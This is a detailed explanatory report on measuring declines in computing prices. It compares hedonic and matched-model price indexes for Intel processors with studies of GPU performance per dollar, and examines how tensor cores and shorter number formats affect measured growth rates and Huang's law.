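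The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' Producer Price Index tracks the prices American producers charge. Flamm calculates that the index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year from 1995 to 2004, 38% a year from 2005 to 2007, 11% a year from 2007 to 2011, and only 3% a year from late 2011 to early 2015. A price takes 3.3 years to fall tenfold at 50% a year, and 76 years at 3%. The last value in the *Producer Price Index by Industry* series for microprocessors, for March 2015, was 46.1 (with June 2007 as 100), barely below the 46.3 of the previous November. The agency then stopped publishing the series, apparently for confidentiality reasons.

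Byrne and colleagues found that Intel became less likely to cut a desktop chip's list price within a year of launch. It did so for every chip launched in 2000 or 2001, about 60% of those launched between 2004 and 2009, and about 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2012. Intel may really have stopped cutting prices, or it may have started giving discounts that did not appear on the list. It does not release the prices its large customers pay.

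### How a matched-model index can miss a price fall

A matched-model index follows the same products from one period to the next and averages the changes in their prices. This keeps quality constant, but the index misses improvements that arrive only through new products. Take four invented chips:

| Chip | Performance | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $100 | $100 |
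| B | 200 | $200 | $200 |
| C | 200 | Not yet on sale | $100 |
| D | 400 | Not yet on sale | $200 |

Only A and B are on sale in both years. Neither changes in price, so the index is flat, even though C offers the same performance as B for half the price. In year 3, the index will compare C and D with their own year 2 prices. If those prices don't change either, the index will stay flat no matter how good the new chips are. If the manufacturer had cut A to $50 and B to $100 when C and D came out, the index would have correctly fallen by half. Intel used to make such price cuts, so the official index worked well until the early 2000s.

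A regression can compare different chips with each other. Economists call the result a hedonic index:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in year 2, 0 in year 1)

Here b measures how steeply price rises with performance, and d is the change in log price at a given level of performance. Using only the chips that are new in each year, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In both years, the chip with twice the performance costs twice as much, so b = 1.
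2. The average log price is the same in both years.
3. The average log performance rises by ln 2, or 0.69.
4. So d = 0 − 1 × 0.69 = −0.69, and since e^(−0.69) = 0.5, the quality-adjusted price has halved.

Leaving A and B in the year 2 data would reduce the estimated fall to 19%. The regression would give their old list prices as much weight as the prices of C and D, although few customers would pay $200 for B when C costs $100.

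Intel's real chips followed a similar pattern. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of the i3-2100, which Intel listed at $120 from its launch in early 2011 until it was discontinued in early 2013. Its successor, the i3-3210, was slightly faster, used less power and cost $117. In 11 of the 15 quarter-to-quarter comparisons from early 2016 to late 2019, Intel did not change the price of any continuing chip in the paper's data.

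### Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's index

Byrne and colleagues ran this kind of regression on Intel's desktop chips from 2000 to 2013, using SPEC scores to measure performance. Their preferred version used only list prices from each chip's first four quarters on the market. The table gives the average yearly change in price.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on performance, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
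| Regression on performance, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Regression on technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

The four indexes roughly agree until 2004. After that, the official index's decline slows sharply, while the preferred one keeps falling at about the same rate. Such regressions usually control for quality using technical features, like clock speed and the number of cores. Byrne and colleagues argue that these features became a poor guide to quality once clock speeds stalled. The regression on features implied that chips did not improve at all between 2010 and 2013, although their SPEC scores kept rising.

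A fall of 42% a year in this index does not imply a matching rise in performance per dollar. Price was proportional to performance in the invented example, but in Byrne and colleagues' data b was about 2.6 for most years after 2007, so a chip with twice the performance cost about six times as much. The index therefore counts a doubling of speed as a sixfold gain in quality. That may suit someone who needs the fastest possible single chip, but someone who can spread the work over many cheaper chips would value speed less.

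Their figures show performance growing by 29% a year and the average list price of new chips falling by 11% a year, which implies that performance per dollar grew by about 45% a year. Treating the index as the inverse of price-performance would give 72% to 85%. Even 45% is probably too high. The average price covers only chips with SPEC scores. It fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while the average for chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170. The tested chips had probably shifted toward cheaper models, which already offered more performance per dollar.

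Data from Adams and Sawyer avoid this problem by holding price roughly constant. Among Intel chips listed at $200 to $299, the average PassMark score rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, which is 11.5% a year, or a doubling every 6.4 years. Chips listed at $300 to $399 improved at almost the same rate. These averages cover the chips Intel offered rather than those it sold, and they would miss any growth in unlisted discounts. Still, the rate is far below that of the 1990s.

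### Flamm's evidence for a real slowdown

Flamm also used Intel's list prices, from 1996 to 2014, but included older chips and controlled for technical features and chip design instead of SPEC scores. In his preferred index, prices fell by 50% a year between late 2001 and early 2004, and then by 10% a year until the start of 2006. They fell by 35% a year over the next three years, when Intel replaced its Pentium 4 line with a much better design. From late 2010 to mid-2014, they fell by only 3.5% a year. Prices at internet retailers, which he could follow until 2010, showed a similar pattern of faster and slower declines.

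Flamm's main objection to Byrne and colleagues is that a performance score leaves out other things that affect a chip's price, such as its manufacturing cost and power use. He simulated ten million chips whose prices fell by $10 between two periods for any given set of features. A regression that controlled only for speed estimated a fall of $75. One expensive feature also made chips faster, so the regression put the price of a unit of speed at $4.13 instead of the true $4. Average speed rose by 500 units between the periods, so this 13-cent error overstated the fall in price by $65. The simulation shows how this bias can arise, but the size of the bias depends on numbers that Flamm made up.

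*A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors* (Sawyer and So, 2017), by two economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, provides evidence from real chips. According to Flamm, Sawyer and So reproduced the fast price decline after 2009 using first-year prices and SPEC scores, but found a much slower decline when they added technical features as controls. The choice of controls therefore explains most of the disagreement. But Sawyer and So also attributed the slowdown in the official index to a major producer's change in pricing, which supports Byrne and colleagues on that point.

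Flamm then looked for signs of hidden discounts by comparing list and retail prices for 163 Intel models from 2000 to 2010. If Intel had begun to discount older chips without changing their list prices, retail prices should have started to drop faster relative to list prices. He found no such change after 2006. This is only moderate evidence against hidden discounts, because his data end just before the years when the indexes differ most. Byrne and colleagues also point out that large customers may get discounts that never reach retailers. They cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

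Flamm's index also has a weakness, because it misses improvements in value that arrive with new chip designs. He compares prices in pairs of months and lets each design have its own price level. When a new design appears in the second month, its price level absorbs any improvement in value, so the estimated price change comes only from older designs. This makes the index behave much like a matched-model index. From late 2010 to mid-2014, his matched-model version fell by 2.3% a year, close to the 3.5% a year from his regression.

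In a regression for late 2017, Adams and Sawyer added a separate term for new chips. The general price change was then zero, because no continuing chip had changed in price, but the new chips cost 27% less than their features predicted.

The true decline in quality-adjusted prices probably lies between the two estimates. In a study of laptop processors that Byrne and colleagues cite, prices fell by 20% to 30% a year over about a decade and more slowly after 2010. Memory chip prices, which don't depend on Intel's price lists, also suggest a slowdown. Flamm reports that the Bank of Korea's export price index for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2% a year until 2016. Byrne and colleagues wondered why computer prices had not kept falling as fast as their processor index. In Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in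 semiconductors provides hope*, they suggest that the official computer index may also have measurement problems.

Price declines can slow even when technical progress doesn't. Flamm notes that Intel set out to raise its profit margins after 2010, when its rival AMD was weak. If Intel kept more of the savings from better manufacturing, improvement in consumer price-performance would have slowed more than improvement in the technology.

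### The official indexes since 2015

*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) describes the regression that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted for desktop processors in January 2018. The method draws on both sides of the dispute. It always includes a performance score and adds whichever technical features best predict the prices of chips held out of the regression. It excludes chips more than 15 months old. The first estimate was a price rise of 0.7% in a quarter, with a standard error of about 6%. Byrne and colleagues' rate of 42% a year would be a fall of about 13% a quarter. The estimate is weak evidence against such a fast decline in early 2018, because it covers only one quarter. The agency extended the approach to server processors that July, in *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors* (2018), and the first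 estimate was no change.

Because the published microprocessor series ends in 2015, figures for 2025 and 2026 are available only for broader groups of products. YCharts' *US Producer Price Index* puts the index for the whole semiconductor industry at 29.65 in November 2025 (with December 1998 as 100), 3.5% lower than a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics index for the industry's main products then rose 3% between December 2025 and April 2026. The bureau's series for semiconductors and other electronic components together rose 13% between November 2025 and March 2026, and a bureau series with the same title rose another 3% between May and September.

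Semiconductor prices fell by a factor of 83 between 1987 and 2017, or about 14% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Manufacturing*. From 2017 to 2022, they fell by about 3% a year.

The industry index's recent readings are a poor guide to AI hardware, because the index covers everything from simple components to advanced processors. It hardly fell between late 2023 and late 2025, while Epoch AI's measure of AI chips improved by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

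### All kinds of computation

Data on Intel's processors and on GPUs can both show a slowdown even if computation as a whole kept getting cheaper at the old rate. Much of the evidence for the earlier tenfold gain every four years comes from CPUs, whereas AI Impacts' later estimate comes from GPUs. Buyers who switched from CPUs to GPUs when GPUs became cheaper for suitable work would have got a one-time gain that appears in neither trend.

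The long series offer some support for this. AI Impacts noticed that Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, which seem to include only CPUs, drop off sharply in the last few years before 2014. Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware, which moves to GPUs in later years, shows no such drop-off. Its prices fell tenfold about every three years between 1997 and 2015, but AI Impacts found the list dubious, so it is weak evidence.

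Grace also found that computation in 2017 often looked much cheaper than past trends would have predicted, despite the apparent slowdown. Either a period of fast growth that the data missed or a bad conversion between performance measures would explain this. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a data series that covers both CPUs and GPUs through the 2000s and weights them by buyers' spending, similar to the one Epoch AI now keeps for AI chips.

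## GPU purchase prices since 2006

Most AI computation runs on GPUs, so several groups have measured how quickly GPU performance per dollar improves. The first two estimates of the doubling time differed by a factor of about three. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organization, found a doubling every 1.5 years. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found much slower progress, which Epoch AI later summarized as a doubling every 4.4 years. Over a decade, performance per dollar would increase about 100-fold at the first rate but only about fivefold at the second.

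Most later estimates fall between two and three years. The remaining differences come mainly from which chips each group included. Adjusting prices for inflation matters much less.

### The two early estimates

The Median Group used the peak FP32 speeds of 223 NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu reused these data for their 2022 study and found errors in the group's estimates, which the group then corrected. They do not say what the errors were. They also distrusted the oldest entries. Of the 15 GPUs they list from before 2006, only the chip in Microsoft's Xbox 360 game console had a published FLOP/s figure, and they could not tell where the Median Group had found the other figures. If those figures were too low, the trend would look too steep.

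The Median Group also gave more weight to chips with better price-performance, because its data points did not fall on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Its estimate therefore depends more on some parts of the period than on others.

AI Impacts found the GPU with the lowest price per FLOP/s in each ten-day period and fitted an exponential trend to these minimums. It did this separately for launch prices and for the prices online shops charged later, adjusting both for inflation using consumer prices. Before analyzing the shop prices, it removed the cheapest 5% of listings because many were brief offers on a few cards.

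| Type of operation | Tenfold time, launch prices (years) | Tenfold time, shop prices (years) | 95% interval, shop prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 | 17 | 16.3–18.1 |
| FP16 | 8 | 10 | 8.8–11 |
| FP16 multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | 4–5.2 |

The last row covers operations that multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, as tensor cores do. The FP32 data start in 2007 for launch prices and 2011 for shop prices, and the FP16 data start in 2014 and 2015, respectively.

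Epoch AI's figure of 4.4 years for the doubling time does not appear in AI Impacts' results. It corresponds to a tenfold improvement in price-performance every 14.7 years, about midway between AI Impacts' two FP32 estimates. AI Impacts preferred the slower estimate, which implies a doubling every 5.1 years, because it uses shop prices, which are closer to what people paid.

Shop prices gave a slower trend partly because they started lower. The Radeon HD 5850 launched at $259 but sold for about $185 in March 2011. The best shop deal then was about a quarter cheaper per FLOP/s than the best at launch prices. AI Impacts found that using launch prices from 2011 on lengthened that tenfold time from 12.5 to 13.5 years. The lower starting price is about enough to explain the rest of the gap. If both series ended at the same level, it would cut the nine-year gain from 4.5-fold to 3.3-fold, a tenfold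 time of about 17 years.

The interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years understates the uncertainty in AI Impacts' estimate. All of its shop prices came from Passmark, which had 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs. A second dataset contained errors, such as low-priced sales in 2014 of a card released in 2016, so AI Impacts used it only as a check. That dataset alone gave a tenfold time of about 12 years. Cryptocurrency miners also pushed up GPU prices in 2017, but ending the series before then only changed the result from 17 years to 16.

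Tracking only the lowest prices also leaves few data points. AI Impacts found no FP32 launch price below the 2017 record of $0.03 per billion FLOP/s. It offered $20 to anyone in a Facebook group who could find one, and nobody had claimed the money after two months. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu counted nine data points behind the multiply-add trend and considered them too few to support an estimate.

### The 2022 study of 470 GPUs

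To get a larger sample, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu combined the Median Group's 223 GPUs with 413 from Sun and colleagues' 2019 dataset, which covers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. They then removed duplicates, products that differed only in name, and everything released before 2006, which left 470 GPUs.

The data start in 2006 partly because earlier performance figures could not be verified. GPUs also became usable for general computing only around 2005, and CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming them, did not exist until 2007. An earlier GPU could draw graphics quickly, but its FLOP/s would be a poor measure of how much other work it could do.

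| GPUs | Number | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar (years) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 |
| Used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 |
| Best value in each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 |
| All with FP16 data, FP16 | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 |

For the machine learning group, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu collected the GPUs named in 75 papers on milestone AI models. They found 42 different GPUs, 26 of which were in their dataset. The group's doubling time of 2.07 years is the shortest of the four, but with so few chips, the interval easily includes the 2.46 years for all GPUs.

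They suspected that the faster rate reflected a change in what researchers bought. The older GPUs in this group had average price-performance, while the latest were among the best available. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, it improves 16-fold in ten years. But if researchers start with average GPUs and end with ones twice as good as average, the price-performance of the GPUs they use improves 32-fold. This looks like a doubling every two years, although the technology improved no faster. Such a shift can't continue for long, because buyers eventually reach the best chips on sale.

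The best-value GPUs improved more slowly than GPUs overall. Their price-performance doubled every 2.95 years, compared with every 2.46 years for the full sample. Over 15 years, those rates give gains of 34-fold and 68-fold, so the best-value GPUs lost about half of their lead over the average GPU. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu describe the difference as statistically significant, but the intervals for the two doubling times overlap slightly, and the 57 best-value chips are also part of the full sample.

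The researchers settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years as the best estimate for the period, because the full sample gave the most precise estimate and they had a reason to discount the faster rate for machine learning. They considered anything below two years or above three implausible, which excludes both early estimates. The full sample counts a card that few people bought as much as a popular one.

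Prices were missing for many GPUs, which could have biased the results. To check, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu plotted the speeds of 1,848 GPUs, with or without a known price. The trend was almost the same as in their main sample, although the GPUs with prices tended to be faster.

### Epoch AI's updates in 2023 and 2024

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) looked at chips used in notable AI experiments since 2010, including Google's TPUs. For the 33 chips with price data, FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. For GPUs in general, the doubling time was again 2.5 years.

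Epoch AI used inflation-adjusted launch prices where possible. Google rented out TPUs instead of selling them, so for these and a few other chips Epoch AI estimated purchase prices from Google Cloud's July 2023 rental prices, assuming a 40% profit margin. For an older chip, this estimate may be well below what the chip cost when it was new, which would make older hardware look like better value and price-performance seem to improve more slowly.

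FP32 became a poor measure for AI chips because AI developers were moving to 16-bit formats and tensor cores. In the 2023 data, AI chips offered less FP32 performance per dollar than ordinary GPUs. Epoch AI attributed this partly to the number format and partly to features that FP32 speed doesn't measure, such as memory and fast connections between chips.

In 2024 Epoch AI launched a database of AI hardware and reported that leading AI chips had become 30% more cost-effective each year, a doubling every 2.6 years. The database covers chips that developers used to train notable models and others clearly built for machine learning, and Epoch AI has since expanded it to more than 180 chips. Epoch AI takes launch prices from news reports and price archives when data sheets don't give them.

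The calculation behind the 30% differs from the earlier ones in two ways. Epoch AI divided the price of a DGX, NVIDIA's eight-GPU server, by eight, so each GPU's price includes a share of the server and its internal connections. It then adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, converting everything to October 2022 prices.

Including the server slows the measured rise in prices if GPUs get more expensive faster than the equipment around them. In a hypothetical case, a GPU's price triples from $10,000 to $30,000 while the server cost per GPU stays at $10,000, so the total doubles from $20,000 to $40,000. If the new GPU is six times as fast, performance per dollar doubles for the GPU alone and triples with the server included. The second figure is closer to the improvement a data center owner gets, since a GPU can't run without a server.

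### NVIDIA's data-center GPUs

The longest of these studies, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), covers 102 data center GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025. Flamm, one of its four authors, also studied Intel's processor prices.

The analysis excludes gaming and workstation cards because graphics features affect their prices. NVIDIA sells more than 90% of data-center GPUs, so its products are a reasonable guide to what most AI developers have used. The analysis fits an exponential trend to each measure, using peak speeds without sparsity. It switches to tensor-core speeds from the point they became available, and this switch raises the measured growth.

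| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 1.4 |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 1.7 |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.0 |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 40.8% | 2.0 |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31.3% | 2.5 |

The prices are nominal. At 14.8% a year, they would rise 12-fold in 18 years, which offsets much of the gain in speed. FP16 speed grows 62.3% a year, but FP16 speed per dollar grows 41% a year (1.623 ÷ 1.148 = 1.41).

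Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. The division above combines speeds for all 102 with prices for those 68, and its result is almost exactly the 40.8% they found using the 68 alone. The GPUs with known prices therefore gained speed at about the same rate as the full set, but the other 34 may still have had unusual prices.

Even the known prices are uncertain. NVIDIA usually doesn't announce a retail price for its top data-center GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own prices, often for customized products. The paper describes the launch price as more of a theoretical notion than a published number. It infers the B300's launch price from the price of a system that contains several B300s.

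The prices also vary widely, from $1,300 to $55,000, because NVIDIA sells lower-end cards alongside its flagships. On a logarithmic scale, release date accounts for only 54% of the variation in price, compared with 90% of the variation in FP16 speed per dollar. A growth trend therefore fits price-performance much better than it fits price.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also studied 18 GPUs that were among the fastest of their year. Their FP16 speed grew by 68.7% a year, slightly faster than that of the whole range, but their launch prices rose by 22.7% a year. Speed per dollar therefore grew more slowly, by about 38% a year in FP16 and 29% in FP32.

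### Comparing the estimates

The table converts the main results to growth in performance per dollar. "Real" means adjusted for inflation. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu mention no adjustment, so their rates are probably nominal.

| Study and chips | Period | Format | Price basis | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group, 223 GPUs | To 2018 | FP32 | Launch | 59% | 1.5 |
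| AI Impacts, best deals at launch | 2007–2020 | FP32 | Launch, real | 20% | 3.8 |
| AI Impacts, best deals in shops | 2011–2020 | FP32 | Shop, real | 15% | 5.1 |
| Epoch AI 2022, all 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Launch, probably nominal | 33% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI 2022, 26 machine learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Launch, probably nominal | 40% | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI 2022, 57 best-value GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Launch, probably nominal | 26% | 2.95 |
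| Epoch AI 2023, 33 AI chips | 2010–2023 | FP32 | Launch or rental, real | 39% | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI 2024, leading AI chips | To 2024 | Not specified | Launch with server, real | 30% | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 68 NVIDIA GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP16 | Launch, nominal | 41% | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 68 NVIDIA GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP32 | Launch, nominal | 31% | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 18 fastest GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP16 | Launch, nominal | 38% | 2.2 |
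| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 18 fastest GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP32 | Launch, nominal | 29% | 2.8 |

**The deflator.** To adjust a growth rate for inflation, multiply the growth factors:

1 + real growth = (1 + nominal growth) × (1 + inflation)

US consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year between 2007 and 2025. Adjusting Del Sozzo and colleagues' results for this inflation raises FP16 growth from 41% to 44% a year and FP32 growth from 31% to 35%, and shortens the doubling times by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 years. The adjustment has a similar effect on Epoch AI's spending-weighted series.

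The choice of price index affects the estimate even less than the choice of whether to adjust for inflation. Our World in Data uses consumer prices to deflate launch prices from the Epoch AI database used for the 30% estimate. If consumer prices rose by 2.5% a year and the data-industry index by 1%, switching to consumer prices would raise the estimate from 30% to about 32%. An industry index could also remove part of the improvement being measured, as a quality-adjusted index would.

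Inflation can't explain the disagreement between the early studies. Prices in general would have had to fall by about a quarter every year for an inflation adjustment to turn the Median Group's 59% annual growth into AI Impacts' 20%. AI Impacts also found slower progress than Hobbhahn and Besiroglu despite adjusting for inflation, which raises the measured rate of progress.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's FP32 estimates show how much the choice of GPUs affects measured growth in price-performance, since they all use the same data and prices. Growth ranges from 26% a year for the best-value GPUs to 40% for those in machine learning papers. This difference is several times the effect of inflation, although small samples may account for some of it.

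The choice of GPUs has an even larger effect on the trends in speed and price separately. In the 2022 data, the speed of all GPUs doubled every 2.31 years and speed per dollar every 2.46 years, which implies that launch prices rose by only about 2% a year, roughly in line with inflation. The prices of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs rose by 14.8% a year, but their speed also grew much faster. The faster price growth nearly offset the faster speed growth, so FP32 speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years in both samples. That agreement is partly coincidence, because the NVIDIA figure includes tensor cores and the other does not.

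Del Sozzo and colleagues describe their results as very different from Epoch AI's later ones. By their comparison, FP32 speed grew by 51% a year in their data and 28% in Epoch AI's. They attribute the gap to the wider variety of chips in Epoch AI's data and to its separate treatment of tensor cores. But FP32 speed per dollar grew at nearly the same rate in both, by 31% a year in their data and 30% in Epoch AI's. FP16 speed per dollar differed more, growing by 41% a year in their data and 30% in Epoch AI's.

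The same is true of their comparison with a study by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, which found that the price of GPU computation fell by about 24% a year. That study covers GPUs from laptop to data-center models and leaves out tensor cores. A 24% fall in price means a 32% rise in speed per dollar, almost the same as Del Sozzo and colleagues' 31%. But the separate trends they quote from the study, a 23% rise in speed and a 1% fall in prices each year, imply a rise closer to 25%.

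AI Impacts' slow rates are harder to reconcile. Its focus on the best deals explains part of the gap, since Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also found slower growth when they kept only the best value in each month. But that growth was still 26% a year, compared with AI Impacts' 20%. The end date probably explains some of the remaining difference, because AI Impacts' series stops in January 2020, after more than two years without a new record.

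Later chips suggest that the slowdown in the best FP32 price-performance was real. The AI chip with the most computation per dollar in Epoch AI's 2023 data was a gaming card, AMD's RX 7900 XTX. It provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over an assumed two-year life, or 6.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, about twice the 2017 record of 3.3 × 10¹⁰. The RX 7600, the $270 card from the forum post on accelerating growth, reached 7.9 × 10¹⁰. By either card's figure, the best FP32 price-performance took about five or six years to double, while NVIDIA put much of its effort into tensor cores and 16-bit speed.

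## How number formats and memory change the measured rate

According to their data sheets, NVIDIA's fastest data-center GPUs became about 7 times as fast at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic between 2016 and 2025, and about 660 times as fast in the fastest format each chip supported. The difference comes from tensor cores and from numbers with fewer bits, so a growth rate for FLOP/s per dollar means little unless the analyst says which operations it counts. FLOP/s also leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a model.

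### Fewer bits per number

Semiconductor Engineering's *One More Time* notes that the numbers in an operation may have 4, 8 or 16 bits. A floating-point number uses one bit for its sign, several for an exponent that sets how large or small it can be, and the rest for a fraction that sets its precision.

A chip multiplies two fractions using a form of long multiplication, combining every bit of one with every bit of the other. The last column below counts these combinations. The count includes each fraction's leading 1, which the format doesn't store because it is nearly always there, so FP32 multiplies 24 bits by 24 bits.

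| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Bit combinations per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 121 |
| FP8 (a common version) | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Halving the number of bits cuts a multiplier's circuitry by more than half and also reduces the energy each multiplication uses. In 2014 Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, put a 32-bit floating-point multiplication at 3.7 picojoules and a 16-bit one at 1.1, on a manufacturing process that was already several years old.

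Speed rises less steeply than the table suggests, because the chip must also store and move the numbers, and that work shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the bits usually doubles the speed. NVIDIA's B300 is an exception, running FP4 about 3.1 times as fast as FP8.

FP4 can represent only zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make the format usable, NVIDIA's version stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so a block of tiny numbers and a block of large ones can both use the full set of values. With the scale factor, each number takes 4.5 bits on average.

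### Tensor cores and sparsity

An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds a third in each clock cycle, which counts as two operations. The first tensor cores, in the V100 of 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 grids of FP16 numbers and added a third grid. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 operations per cycle. The V100 has 5,120 ordinary cores for FP32 and 640 tensor cores, and both run at about 1.53 billion cycles per second:

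- ordinary cores: 5,120 × 2 × 1.53 billion = 15.7 trillion FLOP/s
- tensor cores: 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion = 125 trillion FLOP/s

Tensor cores need fewer instructions and reads to do the same arithmetic. One instruction starts all 128 operations, and the core reads each number in the two grids once and uses it in four multiplications. Doing the 64 multiplications separately would mean reading 128 numbers instead of 32. These savings apply only to matrix multiplication.

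The A100 introduced sparsity support in 2020. The feature requires at least two of every four consecutive numbers to be zero. Developers usually meet this requirement by setting the two smallest weights in each group of four to zero, then training the model further to recover its accuracy. The chip stores only the other two weights and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero, which doubles its peak speed. Many workloads can't use sparsity, but counting the doubled speed raises growth in FP16 speed per dollar from 41% to 50% a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data.

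### From the P100 to the B300

The table gives peak speeds in trillions of FLOP/s, without sparsity, from NVIDIA's data sheets. The last column uses the fastest floating-point format on each chip. (The H100's FP8 speed happens to equal its FP16 speed with sparsity.)

| Chip | Year | FP32, ordinary cores | FP16, with tensor cores from 2017 | Fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 21.2 (FP16) |
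| V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | 125 (FP16) |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 312 (FP16) |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) |
| B200 | 2024 | 75 | 2,250 | 9,000 (FP4) |
| B300 | 2025 | 75 | 2,250 | 14,000 (FP4) |

These speeds imply the following growth rates:

| Measure | Gain, 2016–2025 | Growth per year | Average gain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 7.1-fold | 24% | 3-fold |
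| FP16, with tensor cores | 106-fold | 68% | 13-fold |
| Fastest format | 660-fold | 106% | 37-fold |

The first rate is close to the one Epoch AI reported in 2024 for its wider hardware database, where raw operations per second rose by about 20% a year, excluding any gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

The GB300, which is the B300 GPU sold with a CPU, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after adjusting for inflation. If the B300 costs the same as the GB300, speed per dollar over nine years improved only 1.3-fold (3% a year) for FP32 on ordinary cores, 19-fold for FP16, and 120-fold for the fastest format.

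The B300 is no faster than the B200 in FP16 but more than 50% faster in FP4. The neglect of 64-bit speed that AI Impacts noticed in the 2010s has returned. In NVIDIA's top GPUs, 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 and then fell, so a scientist who needs that precision would see a decline even as FP4 speed rises. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64-bit precision.

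### Testing Huang's law

Huang's law requires a 25-fold gain every five years, or 90% a year. By the table's figures, only the fastest format meets that rate, with an average gain of 37-fold. FP16 falls well short, and FP32 on ordinary cores is further still from that rate.

The measured gain in speed depends on the number format and the period. Speed in each GPU's fastest format rose 16-fold from the V100 in 2017 to the H100 in 2022. It rose 45-fold from the A100 in 2020 to the B300 in 2025, because NVIDIA moved from FP16 through FP8 to FP4 in those five years. FP16 speed rose only 8-fold and 7-fold over the same periods.

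Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law compares FP16 on old chips with FP4 on new ones, although a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one. This mismatch nearly doubles the estimated rate of progress. They also consider it implausible that bit widths will keep shrinking.

The 660-fold gain is the product of a 106-fold rise in FP16 speed, a 2-fold gain from moving from FP16 to FP8, and a 3.1-fold gain from moving from FP8 to FP4. Shorter formats therefore increased speed about 6.2-fold in nine years, or 22% a year. A four-bit format can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit. If each halving doubled speed, the remaining gain would be fourfold, which would be used up in about seven years at 22% a year. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes models would work with one-bit numbers throughout.

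### A one-time jump in a fitted trend

Holding the format fixed is hard because NVIDIA's data-center GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016. Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for those older chips. This is a reasonable record of what users could do, since someone training a model in 2012 would have used FP32 anyway. But their FP16 trend then includes both a change of format and the arrival of tensor cores. The FP16 speed they use equals the FP32 speed of a chip's ordinary cores until 2015, then is twice that speed on the P100 and eight times that speed on the V100.

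An invented series shows what such a jump does to a fitted trend. Suppose speed grows by exactly 25% a year from 2007 to 2025, except that in 2017 a new kind of core makes every later chip eight times as fast as it would otherwise have been. An analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of the 19 yearly values:

1. Without the jump, the slope would be ln 1.25 = 0.22 a year.
2. With the jump after the tenth of 19 points, least squares adds 0.079 × ln 8 = 0.16 to the slope.
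3. The fitted growth rate is e^(0.22 + 0.16) − 1, or about 47% a year.

Apart from the jump, speed in this series never grew by more than 25% a year. The fitted line predicts a gain of about 48-fold over another decade, whereas growth of 25% a year would give 9-fold. Extending the line assumes more jumps of the same kind, but the fit provides no reason to expect them.

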